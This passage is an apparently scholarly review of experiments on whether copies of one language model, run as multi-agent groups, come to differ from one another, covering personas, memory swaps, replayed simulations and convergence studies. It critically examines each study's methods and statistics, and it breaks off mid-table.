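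In preliminary trials with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Riedl varied the size of the group and the temperature. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, while raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. A higher temperature plausibly helps because agents that draw their guesses at random are less likely to all change them in the same way.

The main experiment compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each:

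- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the middle of the possible range.
- The persona prompt added a paragraph of character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who was fond of classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and also told agents to think about what the others might guess, consider whether they were tending high or low, and adjust to complement them.

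To find out whether the agents in a group had become different, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and fitted a series of statistical models to the result. In words, the fullest model is

deviation = average + round + agent + (agent × time) + noise

The term for the round accounts for shifts that the whole group makes together after feedback. The term for the agent lets one agent guess consistently higher than another, and the last term before the noise lets some agents change their guesses faster than others. Riedl counted a group as differentiated if adding either of the agent terms significantly improved the fit. With two tests at the 5% level, up to about 10% of groups without real differences would be counted as differentiated.

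With GPT-4.1, more groups passed when the agents had personas, and still more when the agents were also told to think about the others. Riedl describes the differences in groups with neither as random noise and temporary drift, and says that personas gave agents stable preferences, which became distinct roles when the agents also thought about each other. Agents often referred to their personas' lives in their reasoning. One justified a cautious first guess by its persona's experience of corralling cattle.

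Results from four other models complicate this account. The table shows what share of the 100 groups for each model and prompt tested as differentiated.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Most groups passed without any persona, far more than the 10% expected by chance. Personas raised the pass rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Judging by these figures, copies with the same short prompt and no assigned character come to guess differently from one another during a game.

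It is less clear whether the differences would last. An agent reads its own past guesses before making the next one. If a random draw gives one agent 30 and another 20 in an early round, they go on to search different ranges, and their guesses may stay apart for the rest of a short game. The statistical models assume that the noise in each round is independent, so such a path can look like a permanent difference in level. Riedl checked whether some agents adjusted faster than others. They did in 32% of groups, but this did not account for all the differences in level. Because the game ends when the group finds the number, there is little opportunity to see whether an agent that has been guessing high will continue to do so.

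Differences between agents did not always help the group either. Llama 3.1 8B had differentiated agents in 86% of plain groups, but only 11% of those groups found the target. Most still alternated between totals that were too high and too low. GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly among the three prompts. The agents have to differ in a way that brings their total to the target, and an agent that always guesses too high may only give the others more to correct.

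The content of the personas seemed to make little difference. Riedl drew them from a set of twenty and found no sign that any one of them affected a group's success or speed, or that more varied groups did better. Riedl suggests that agents need some marker to build a difference around, but that it hardly matters which. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where bare labels freed the agents from the symmetry trap once the instructions explained how to use them. Riedl's last prompt also supplied both a marker and a rule for using it.

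We don't know whether telling agents to think about the others would work on its own, because every agent given that instruction also had a persona. A fourth set of groups, with the instruction but no personas, would have shown how much the personas contributed.

Thinking about other agents can also leave a copy unable to decide. Qwen3, which writes out long chains of reasoning, sometimes kept re-evaluating its guess without settling on one as it tried to work out whether the others had changed theirs. Riedl got the experiment running again by adding an instruction for any agent re-evaluating its guess more than once to repeat its last guess.

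### Villages with families

Larger simulations give agents more kinds of work, but usually more initial differences as well. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18 villagers who produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and discussed who should make what before each chose how to divide its time. They then pooled their output within their community and shared it out according to preferences. Agents got better at making a good as they spent more time on it, which should reward them for sticking to one job.

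In one version, all the villagers started with equal skills. Ji and colleagues report that lock-in, a measure of specialisation, still rose quickly to 0.972 and stayed there. It reached 0.985 when skills differed from the start. The maximum is 1, so even the equally skilled agents appear to have sorted themselves almost perfectly into trades.

The measure can't support that conclusion. It is a cosine, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when the proportions are the same. Ji and colleagues define it in one place as the match between an agent's skills and its preferences, and in another as the match between its skills and its division of labour. Under the second definition, an agent with equal skills that spends a third of its time on each good scores 1, although it is a complete generalist. An agent that makes only one good starts at 0.58, because its skills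 are still equal, and reaches about 0.996 after 30 rounds of practice. Any agent that keeps to a steady routine will end up near 1, whatever the routine is.

Ji and colleagues assigned each villager random preferences for the three goods at the start. If the score compares skills with preferences, a high value would mean that the villagers had practised the skills that matched those preferences, so their specialisation would follow differences that the experimenters had introduced.

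The agents differed at the start in more than their preferences. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. Each agent also had its own ethical bias, a random number that made it stricter or more lenient in judging others. Family membership strongly affected behaviour. In the version with equal skills, 34.2% of proposals about who should do what were between members of the same family, and only 6.9% were between the two families. This is useful evidence that LLM agents respond to kinship, but we can learn little from it about what copies without kin would do.

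Removing the parts of the program that handled emotion, moral judgement and social identity left lock-in almost unchanged, at 0.979 compared with 0.971. Ji and colleagues conclude that stable specialisation comes largely from the language model itself, but it may also be largely an artefact of how lock-in is measured. The figures also warrant caution because the published comparison gives DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini identical values on several measures, down to the last decimal, which would be a strange coincidence for two separate models.

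The villagers also differed in how closely others followed their proposals, and those who made more proposals had more influence. These differences could be a more promising sign of individuality than the trades. Ji and colleagues show that influence remained unequal over time, but this would indicate individuality only if the same agents remained the most influential.

Starting conditions also need to be checked in *Project Sid* (2024), which the El Farol researchers cite among attempts to study how roles and culture develop in large simulated societies. The occupation an agent takes up in such a society is evidence about whether identical agents become distinct only if its neighbours began with the same instructions.

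### Tribes with assigned personalities

Mori and Johnson report three "tribes" among agents that share a limited resource, and here the differences were assigned even more directly. They ran 43 experiments with three or four agents each. In every round, each agent decided whether to request one unit of a scarce resource, such as energy or computing power. It gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone, or held back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. The researchers classified the 154 agents by behaviour as Aggressive (27.3%), Conservative (24.7%) or Opportunistic (48.1%).

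Each agent had received one of six personality prompts. One described the agent as cautious and inclined to stay at home when in doubt, another as optimistic and expecting the bar not to be too crowded, and a third as liking to do the opposite of most people. A "cautious" agent that often stayed at home was therefore following its prompt. Only the "neutral" agents, which received no extra guidance, could have developed a type spontaneously. The base model also varied between experiments, so a difference between neutral agents in different runs might come from the models.

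The "tribes" are clusters that the researchers found by comparing agents across separate experiments, so two members of the Aggressive tribe may never have played together. The agents could not communicate and didn't know who the other players were. The researchers used k-means, which divides any set of data into as many clusters as the user requests. Mori and Johnson say that the clusters are well separated, but acknowledge that the exact wording of the prompts may partly explain them.

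### Deleting the roles

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed the assigned roles from a common arrangement in which three agents running on one model solve problems as a team. Normally, a Planner breaks the problem down, an Executor works out the answer, and a Reviewer criticises the answer and decides whether to submit it. The researchers replaced the role instructions with a single prompt that told each agent it was one of three working together. The agents still took turns in the same order, and each knew its place in it.

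Without roles, the division of labour almost disappeared. On competition mathematics, all three agents gave their own answer in at most 12% of opening rounds with roles and at least 84.6% without them, across three models. The agent in the Planner's place changed most. With roles, it almost never answered the problem itself on two of the models, and did so 18% of the time on the third. Without roles, it answered about 90% of the time or more. For two of the models, the researchers could also compare the agents' full working, and found that without roles the agents in the Planner's and Executor's places largely calculated the same quantities.

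Yang and colleagues point out that the new prompt asked every agent for its current best answer, so some of the duplication came from following instructions. The agents also ran at temperature 0, so randomness added little variation between them. Still, each agent had a number and a place in the queue, and could read what the previous agent had written. A second agent that received a complete solution might have switched to checking it, but in most cases it solved the problem again.

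This did not reduce the accuracy of the team's first attempt, which stayed the same on two models and rose by about five percentage points on the third. The lack of a penalty may be the most important difference from the bar and the guessing game. Three agents that all solve the same problem waste effort, but they can still get it right, and the scoring gives them no incentive to do something else.

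The role instructions did have a large effect on whether an agent approved an answer. With the model Gemma 4, a Reviewer that was free to approve an answer declined 75% of the time, while the third agent in a team without roles declined only 4% of the time. Both were copies of the same model in the same position, and a few sentences of instruction made the Reviewer much stricter. This strictness hurt the team, because it had to submit a wrong answer to get an outside evaluator's useful hints on it.

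In a further test on 400 problems, the researchers kept every role prompt but submitted the answer in each round regardless of the Reviewer's decision. The team corrected 61.3% of its initially wrong answers, up from 19.8%. The Reviewer's power to block submissions had held the team back. An observer who compared only the final scores might have attributed the difference to the agents' characters or skills.

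### What separates the cases

The agents in the bar and the guessing game came to behave differently with no assigned characters, while the mathematicians did the same job three times. One likely reason is that duplication did more harm in the bar and the guessing game. Another is that each agent in the bar had a private note, and each agent in the guessing game had a private list of its own guesses, so chance differences could accumulate. The mathematicians all read the same shared history, so apart from their places in the queue, they had nowhere to store a difference.

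We can't tell from these comparisons which feature matters most, because the studies also used different models, temperatures and prompts. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Houssam El Kandoussi that reports differentiation without assigned roles, so agents without them evidently don't always duplicate each other's work. A direct test would change one feature at a time in the same team, for example by giving each of the mathematicians private notes, or by crediting them only for steps that no other agent had done. If private notes alone made them specialise, scarcity would not be necessary for specialisation. If they specialised only when duplicated steps earned no credit, their roles would look more like sensible responses to the incentives.

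None of these experiments followed an agent into a different task, so none shows that a role outlasts the situation that produced it. In Riedl's plain groups, no role could carry over, because agents remembered only the current game and nothing distinguished them when a new one began. An agent with a persona would keep it, but the experimenter had assigned that persona. The closest result to a successful transfer is still the cocktail party run by Lai and colleagues, whose guests became more generous in a later game, though they did so as a group.

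Agent 18 kept a private note, so it could have carried its considerate habit elsewhere. Torquet and colleagues' experiment with regrouped mice suggests a test. One could run the bar many times, pick the agent that gave way most often in each run, and put twenty of these agents, with their notes, around a new bar. The new bar should stay unusually empty if giving way had become a disposition, but if it was only a role, some of the twenty should soon go in and stay, filling the bar much like the old ones.

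## Experiments that edit, swap or replay what agents remember

Besides moving agents and their notes to a new bar, an experimenter can keep the surroundings the same and give one agent's notes to another. If an agent's character lies in its notes, the agent that receives them should take on that character, and the original agent should lose it when given different notes.

Editing, swapping or replaying agents' memories gives stronger evidence about what causes their behaviour than only watching them. When an agent writes cautious notes and also acts cautiously, the notes may cause the cautious behaviour, or the agent's name and neighbours may cause both. Giving the notes to an agent with a different name and different neighbours separates these explanations.

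If the agents are copies of one model, swapping their entire memories must also swap their tendencies, except for whatever their names and places contribute. An experimenter learns more by swapping memories between agents that also differ in some other way, which shows how much memory matters relative to that difference. Moving only part of a memory is also more informative than a full swap between copies.

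### An authoritarian's memory in other agents

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, by Tom Alisch and colleagues, compares the influence of memory with that of persona. Their fifty agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. At eleven checkpoints, the researchers saved each agent's persona, memory and conversation history, then tested a copy of the agent outside the simulated world.

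The experiment can show whether the agents' individuality is stored in their memory, but not that interaction creates it, because each agent started with a different persona.

In a separate world, Alisch and colleagues added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. On 105 measurements from 40 tasks, it scored about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. The researchers gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents, and gave it twenty ordinary memories, one at a time. All the agents kept their own personas. The table shows how far each combination lay from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

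| Persona | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The researchers say that both swaps moved the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor, and that the memory swap had a slightly larger effect (p = 0.02). Measured from the ordinary agents' 0.19, the shares are 59% for memory and 53% for persona. They add up to more than 100%, so the two influences overlap, as expected. The authoritarian agent wrote its notes while following its persona, so an agent that receives the notes also receives some of the persona's outlook.

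The authoritarian agent with twenty different memories comes closest in this experiment to a set of copies, since only the memory changed. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.075, compared with 0.043 for twenty ordinary personas with the same authoritarian memory. So agents with the same model and instructions can score differently because of their memories alone. But agents with different personas had written those memories, and copies with no persona might write much more similar ones.

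All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian donor, world and model. The donor was also very extreme, and any differences between identical agents would probably be much smaller. Nobody knows whether a memory swap would transfer a slight tendency as reliably as a strong one.

The scale also has a weakness. It measures distance from the ordinary population in any direction, so an agent whose notes contradict its persona might give strange answers and score as unusual without becoming authoritarian. However, the researchers' two-dimensional map places the altered agents between the two groups, which makes this less likely. Testing ordinary agents with one another's memories would show how much a mismatch alone matters.

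### Swaps inside the running world

Alisch and colleagues also restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state and ran it for another day. In one restart, they changed nothing. In another, they gave an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory and conversation history but let it keep its own persona, and in a third they did the reverse.

The authoritarian agent had already fallen silent by then. In the unchanged restart, it took no action on any platform, while the ordinary agent took 49 actions. When given the authoritarian agent's memory and history, the ordinary agent took none. In all 45 of its turns, the reasoning it wrote before acting or stopping was closer in vocabulary to the authoritarian agent's usual reasoning than to its own. The authoritarian agent took only 4 actions when given the ordinary agent's memory and history, though its reasoning was also closer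 in vocabulary to the ordinary agent's in every turn.

The swap clearly affected behaviour, but whether it affected character is less clear. A language model tends to continue the text it has been reading, so a long record of doing nothing makes further inaction likely. The swap also moved the notes and the conversation history together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

A swap between two active, ordinary agents is more informative. Leonard had a lasting partnership with an agent called Mary, and Jacquelynn had one with Lakesha. When Jacquelynn's account was restarted unchanged, it sent 53 messages to particular agents, all of them to Lakesha. After the swap gave it Leonard's memory and history, it sent 1,148, of which 10% went to Lakesha and 37% to Leonard's old partners.

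Mary's behaviour also changed, although nobody had altered Mary. In the unchanged restart, Mary sent 574 messages to Leonard's account. After the swap, Mary sent that account none and sent 30 to the account that now had Leonard's memory, so the partnership had partly moved with the memory. However, Leonard's old account kept answering Mary's public posts because it still followed them on the platform. An agent's surroundings evidently maintain some of its habits even after its memory has been moved.

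When four accounts received another agent's memory and history, their choice between public posts and direct messages moved, on average, 93% of the way to the donor's. When two accounts exchanged only personas, it moved 13%. Both kinds of swap moved the number of actions an agent took 54% of the way to the donor's. These averages come from two pairs of agents in one world.

### Facts and habits in a memory

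A history can hold both facts about the past and examples of how to behave, and the influence of the examples is closer to a disposition. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) separated the two by keeping the history and changing the model that read it. One model completed the first sessions of a long task, such as buying several products that had to fit together, and another then took over with the full record of what the first had thought and done.

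In one example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B searched for products with short phrases and bought the wrong item. When it inherited the history of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, it searched in more detail and bought the right one. Both histories recorded the same correct purchases up to that point, so information about earlier successes could not explain the improvement. Conversely, after reading the small model's history, the larger model became almost as unlikely as the small one to mention budgets or check its work.

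Choi and colleagues measured such changes with a formula:

shift = (v_recipient with donor's history − v_recipient) / (v_donor − v_recipient)

Each *v* is the average measurement of some habit, such as the number of words in a search. The terms without a donor's history come from runs in which each model used its own history. A shift of 0 means the habit did not change, and 1 means the recipient fully matched the donor. The same formula would work for two copies of a model that have become different, as long as the gap between them is large enough to measure.

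Summarising the history greatly reduced the transfer of habits, but it also lowered performance when a weak model took over from a strong one. Qwen3.5-4B completed an average of 28.6% of the remaining tasks when given the full history of a larger model from the same family, and 14.7% when given summaries. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this loss may come from missing facts.

If copies behave similarly, the form of an agent's memory should affect how much character it can keep. The cocktail party guests kept transcripts of their conversations, which contain many examples of their behaviour. The Tokyo agents had only a short summary, which is better suited to recording facts. But copies start with the same habits, so a transcript can only preserve differences that chance or interaction with other agents has already produced.

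More memory doesn't necessarily mean more individuality either. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports a simulation that mainly varied the length of the agents' memory. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, moved around a two-dimensional space and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

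When the agents had different assigned personalities, longer memories turned stable cooperative clusters into clusters that repeatedly formed and collapsed, and finally into scattered agents that betrayed one another. Memory also affected agents with no assigned personality, but they generally kept cooperating because the model's own cooperative tendency dominated. These results describe the whole population, so they don't show whether particular agents became different. They do suggest that a model's trained tendencies can outweigh a long memory.

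### Opinions that override a role

Interaction can also lead agents away from their assigned characters without anyone editing their memories. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents jobs, goals and relationships in a simulated café, where a human researcher joined them as a temporary worker for 75 steps. Eleanor, the café's owner, soon lost her central position, while Leo, a customer, gathered allies who shared his opinions and briefly led the discussion. After Leo stormed into the bar area to confront someone, those allies left for another agent.

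An early version of the paper concludes that agents form their own stances, which override the identities that experimenters assign. Liu cites that version as evidence for emergent individuality. But most of the stances it describes are collective, with agents in a group accepting or rejecting an idea together. If agents running on the same model abandon their assigned roles for a view they all share, they have become more alike, and the shared view most likely comes from their common training.

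A later version makes a more modest claim. Zhang and colleagues interviewed agents about a plan to build a waste incinerator, and eight agents with an environmentalist role moved from 7 to 6 on a seven-point scale. These agents acknowledged the economic arguments but kept the preference the researchers had assigned them.

Two agents in the café that had not messaged each other earlier exchanged 25 messages in the final phase, more than any other pair, and kept disagreeing about how to carry out their joint plans. A single run cannot show whether the same two agents would pair up again.

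### Ten runs of one world

Alisch and colleagues could answer that kind of question because they started their fifty-agent world ten times with the same personas, memories, platforms and schedules. They did not fix the random draws, so the runs differed only through sampling and the resulting changes in timing.

A pair counted as lasting if the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, and about 81 of these became lasting in an average run. Across all runs, 544 pairs lasted in at least one run, and 370 of them did so in only one. Most friendships in this world therefore depended on what happened in a particular run.

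A few pairs were more predictable, with 23 lasting in four or more of the ten runs. Sociable agents have more chances to form the same pair twice, so the researchers compared this count with simulated networks that kept each agent's number of lasting partners but shuffled who the partners were. The shuffled networks averaged 12.2 such pairs. Six real pairs lasted in five or more runs, compared with 2.2 in the shuffled networks.

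Something in the starting conditions must have drawn certain agents together, but having similar personas barely affected whether two agents paired up. The first two hours of contact predicted this better. Pairs in which both agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions during those hours were 1.24 times as likely as average to last. But these emotions added almost nothing to a prediction that already accounted for how much the two had talked in that time.

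The researchers established this recurrence only in their reference configuration of one model and one collection of personas. In ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more runs, although the shuffled networks predicted about two such pairs. Three other collections of personas also showed no excess in five runs each, but these results are inconclusive because the original effect would have been hard to detect in so few runs. With two further models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, agents kept up contact with so many others that it hardly made sense to look for favourite partners.

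### The missing replay

Nobody seems to have published the same kind of replay with agents that start identical. It would be the most direct way to find out where their differences come from. The experimenter would give ten copies the same instructions, no personas and empty notes, then fix each one's name and starting square and run the world ten times with new random draws. Frozen copies would take the same behavioural tests several times at the end of each run. A score could then be divided into five parts:

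score = average + agent + run + (agent × run) + noise

The agent term is the effect that an agent's name and starting square have in every run. The run term is the effect shared by the whole group in one run, such as everyone becoming more cautious. The agent × run term is the effect specific to one agent in one run, and the noise is the variation between repeated tests of the same frozen copy.

If agent 9 became the loner in nearly every run, the cause would be its name or starting position. Conversation might still play a part, since an agent that starts away from most of the others meets fewer of them, but its character would not depend on the details of what anyone said. If a different agent became the loner each time, the cause would have to be the history of that run.

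Some repetition would occur by chance. If all ten agents were equally likely to end up as the most solitary, there would be about a 13% chance that the same agent did so in at least four of the ten runs, and less than a 2% chance in at least five. Ten runs could therefore detect a strong effect of name or position but not a weak one.

The number of loners in each run would also be informative. If every run produced exactly one, regardless of which agent it was, the group would seem to create a role that one agent fills, as in Kaneko and Yomo's model of cells. If some runs produced none and others five, the agents would look more like separate urns, each developing independently.

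An agent alone with its notes still accumulates a history, so the replay would also need a control of ten runs without messages. If the agent × run term were just as large in those runs, conversation would not be the cause.

Experimenters could also restart a run from the middle. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a tool for exploring policy simulations. The tool saves each agent's position, decisions, messages and prompt history after every round, and a user can copy a run up to a chosen round and continue it as a new run. An experimenter could copy a run of identical agents at round 20 and continue it twenty times. If the same agent became the loner in almost every continuation, its character would already have settled by round 20.

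Researchers could also continue a simulation from the same step with and without one particular message. A single comparison would mean little, because tiny changes can alter everything that follows. Repeating it many times could show whether an early remark, such as the first mention of a cave, gave an agent a lasting tendency or only something to talk about.

### A rule that makes agents different

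Liu's Self-Emergence Agent Architecture offers a different way to intervene, by letting an agent edit *P*, its table of probabilities for moving between calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic states. After acting, the agent writes a reflection, *R*, and the program changes the table:

P(t+1) = Normalize(P(t) + η · Δ(R(t)))

Here Δ(R) is a table of changes that a language model extracts from the reflection, and η scales those changes. Normalize rescales each row so that its probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an alert agent has a 12% chance of becoming calm, and its reflection produces a change of 1 in the alert-to-calm cell. With η at 0.05, the chance rises to 0.17/1.05, or about 16%.

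This experiment could be useful because an agent's reflections would depend on what other agents did, so conversation could affect its lasting tendencies. But agents running on the same model might write similar reflections, and their tables would then stay similar despite the rule.

The main results come from the 600-step prototype, which has no language model to write reflections. Instead, the program scores how well the current state's fixed pattern of behaviour suits the agent's three randomly changing needs, and adjusts the agent's preference for that state:

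r = cos(b, n) − 0.80 + ε

V ← V + η · tanh(2r)

The cosine compares the state's behaviour *b* with the needs *n* and equals 1 when their proportions match. ε is small random noise, and *V* is the preference for the current state. A higher *V* makes the agent more likely to enter that state from any other.

Liu ran the prototype with 30 random seeds. By the end, the average distance between two agents' tables had risen from 0.03 to 1.91. A measure of how strongly each agent keeps to one state, where 1 means its moves are completely predictable, rose from 0.25 to 0.84. In the control, agents calculated the same *r* but never used it, and the distance between their tables stayed at 0.

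The control could only have given this result, because agents that start with identical tables and never change them will still have identical tables at the end. The comparison is highly statistically significant, but it shows only that changing the tables changes them. Liu also varied η and found that the distance between agents grew from 1.07 at η = 0.01 to about 2 at 0.05 and above, as one would expect from strengthening the rule.

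The published starting values suggest that the rule would separate the agents even if their needs never changed. At the start, all three needs are equal, and the cosine is 0.88 for the calm state, 0.93 for impulsive, 0.97 for pessimistic and 0.98 for alert. All four exceed the threshold of 0.80, so the program tends to reinforce whichever state an agent is in. One average visit to the alert state multiplies its weight by about 1.07 relative to a state the agent hasn't visited, and thirty visits multiply it about eightfold. Which state gets ahead depends on random draws, as in Pólya's urn.

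Nearly all of the divergence in the prototype is therefore built into its design. Liu's plan includes both isolated agents and agents in a society, but the prototype only compares agents that have the rule with agents that don't.

One result goes beyond the simple urn. Halfway through another set of runs, Liu began penalising each agent for being in its favourite state. All 150 agents abandoned that state and settled into a new one, typically after about 150 steps. An agent in this system keeps its character only while its surroundings reward it. This too follows from the rule, which lowers the preference for any penalised state.

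### Interviews with prepared characters

Liu then had a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, speak for the agents. Each prompt gave the agent's dominant state, its scores for cooperation, risk-taking and expressiveness, and its differences from the group average. The prompt also instructed the model to stay consistent with this profile and match its tone to the dominant state.

The interviews shared less vocabulary when the rule had been active. Liu measured overlap as the number of words two interviews shared divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Over ten seeds, the overlap averaged 0.267 for agents with the rule and 0.391 for controls. This mainly shows that DeepSeek followed its instructions, since a model given the profiles of an impulsive agent and a pessimistic one should describe them in different words.

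The prompts also named the experimental condition, so the model could use information about the experiment when it described how little an agent had changed. One control agent explained its steady character by saying that it "fits the control condition where reflection doesn't update inertia". Hiding the name of the condition would have been an easy improvement.

In a final test, five agents discussed whether to leave their shelter and look for supplies. Each agent's prompt again stated its disposition and told the agent to stay true to it. Afterwards, each agent named the one it agreed with most and the one it agreed with least. Over six seeds, the least popular agent received an average of 77% of the possible "least" votes in groups with the rule and 33% in control groups. Agents in the control groups often answered "none", but agents in the other groups never did.

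Liu interprets the votes as spontaneous social structure, with an outsider and one or more agents at the centre of a consensus. In the discussion published in full, all five agents, including the impulsive agent itself, named the impulsive agent as the one they agreed with least. The alert agent and one of the pessimistic agents were the supposed centres because each received two votes as the most agreeable, but one of each agent's two votes was its own.

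## Evidence that copies of one model stay alike

Liu's five agents had different profiles, but they all picked the same outsider. Copies of one model often behave alike in this way, and some of the studies that document it are much larger than those that report individuality.

### Fifty answers to one request

Giving a model the same request many times is the simplest way to see how alike its copies are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did this with more than 70 models and 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page or a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

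In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. More random sampling reduced the similarity only a little. At a temperature of 2.0, with a rule that discards the least likely words, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8.

Even different models gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. Two versions of the model Qwen independently produced the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If separately trained models can do this, copies of one model are unlikely to be very original.

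The models had no memory of earlier answers and no contact with one another, so these results describe only how identical agents start out. They suggest that the starting tendencies are strong, so a few chance events early on may change little, just as the first few draws barely shift the proportions in a Pólya urn that starts with many balls.

### How alike is 0.8?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got almost the same figure for 15 newer models. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805. But they argue that this is weaker evidence of likeness than it seems, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a language and are roughly the same length.

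The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted answers into ideas, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. So two agents can have quite different ideas and still score as similar on this measure.

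This doesn't explain the whole effect. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also describe their unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured agreement more directly by having a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original researchers' data from 43 models, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river, and 4.5% mentioned a thief, the next most common comparison. This agreement may not be unique to machines, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody has a good human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from online workers, but suspected that LLMs had written most of the answers.

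Agents that agree this strongly can still differ by chance. If ten agents each drew an answer at random from that pool, all ten would mention a river only about 36% of the time (0.902¹⁰). In most groups, at least one agent would write something else, and hundreds of messages would produce many such exceptions that the agents could preserve in their notes.

Changing the prompt can make a model's answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety within each model's answers rose by 66%. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. An agent's notes are part of its prompt too, so copies with different notes may not stay as similar as fresh copies that share a prompt.

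### Errors that coincide

Copies can also get the same questions wrong. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong. If two copies made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 1% of the questions. But if they always missed the same questions, both would be wrong on 10%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If *q* is the probability that a copy gets a particular question wrong, and two copies answer separately, then

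P(both wrong) = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The variance here is between questions. It is 0 if all questions are equally hard for the model, and large if the model consistently gets some right and others wrong. Independent sampling can't remove these consistent errors.

Copies of one model might make the same mistakes even after developing distinct individualities. One copy could become more cautious than another and still give the same wrong date for a battle, because both have the same weights and neither has notes about the battle. Copies that make the same mistakes may therefore have different dispositions.

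### Twenty-four agents choose a letter

Interaction can also make agents more alike when chance has led them to act differently. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. The agents in each population ran on the same model and started with empty memories.

The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed the choices and results of its last five games but left out that the agent belonged to a larger population. Agents earned no points for agreement beyond the pair.

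The populations nevertheless settled on a single letter with all four models tested. Three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one letter, as did agents that could choose from all 26 letters.

In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that had matched in their first game kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Once a letter dominates, five successful games with that letter soon replace the differing early games in every agent's memory. The memories are then identical, so the agents are as interchangeable as they were at the start.

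Different populations could settle on different letters, so early accidents had lasting effects on the whole group, as with urns that share their added balls.

The game also revealed a shared preference that appeared only once agents had a history. In the two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M over Q 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By the third game, they chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, next chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, next chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

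Two agents can have opposite experiences and still drift in the same direction, because the same model interprets both. This is a difficulty for the idea that different histories produce different individuals. Ashery and colleagues found that when they started a population of Llama 3.1 agents that all remembered Q, it switched to M without any outside pressure, because the model's preference outweighed the agents' memories.

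The researchers also added agents that always chose the other letter. With Llama 3, about 2% of the population, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it could take up to 67%. If an agent developed a stubborn preference, its neighbours might adopt it, and the difference between them would disappear. The programmed agents kept their preference only because they ignored their own history.

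The naming game rewards matching, though, so it provides little evidence of what copies do when matching brings no benefit, or when a crowded bar makes it a disadvantage. Its agents also remember only their last five games, so they lose the early experiences that might have kept them different. But Ashery and colleagues cite experiments in which LLMs reached a consensus without any incentive, although this depended on the size of the group.

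### A narrow range of cooperation

Individual differences have more room to appear in a game where each player can choose how often to cooperate. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people had played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who cooperated earned 7 units each. A player who betrayed a cooperating neighbour earned 10, and the neighbour earned nothing. If both betrayed, neither earned anything.

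The researchers tried nine models and chose Llama 4 for the main experiment because its average level of cooperation was closest to people's. They told every agent that it was a high school student playing with human neighbours, so all had the same character. The games used two networks, a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a second version of each game, the program reshuffled the connections every round but kept each agent's number of neighbours the same.

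The table shows how much individuals varied in the share of rounds in which they cooperated, measured by the standard deviation.

| Network | Connections | People | Agents |
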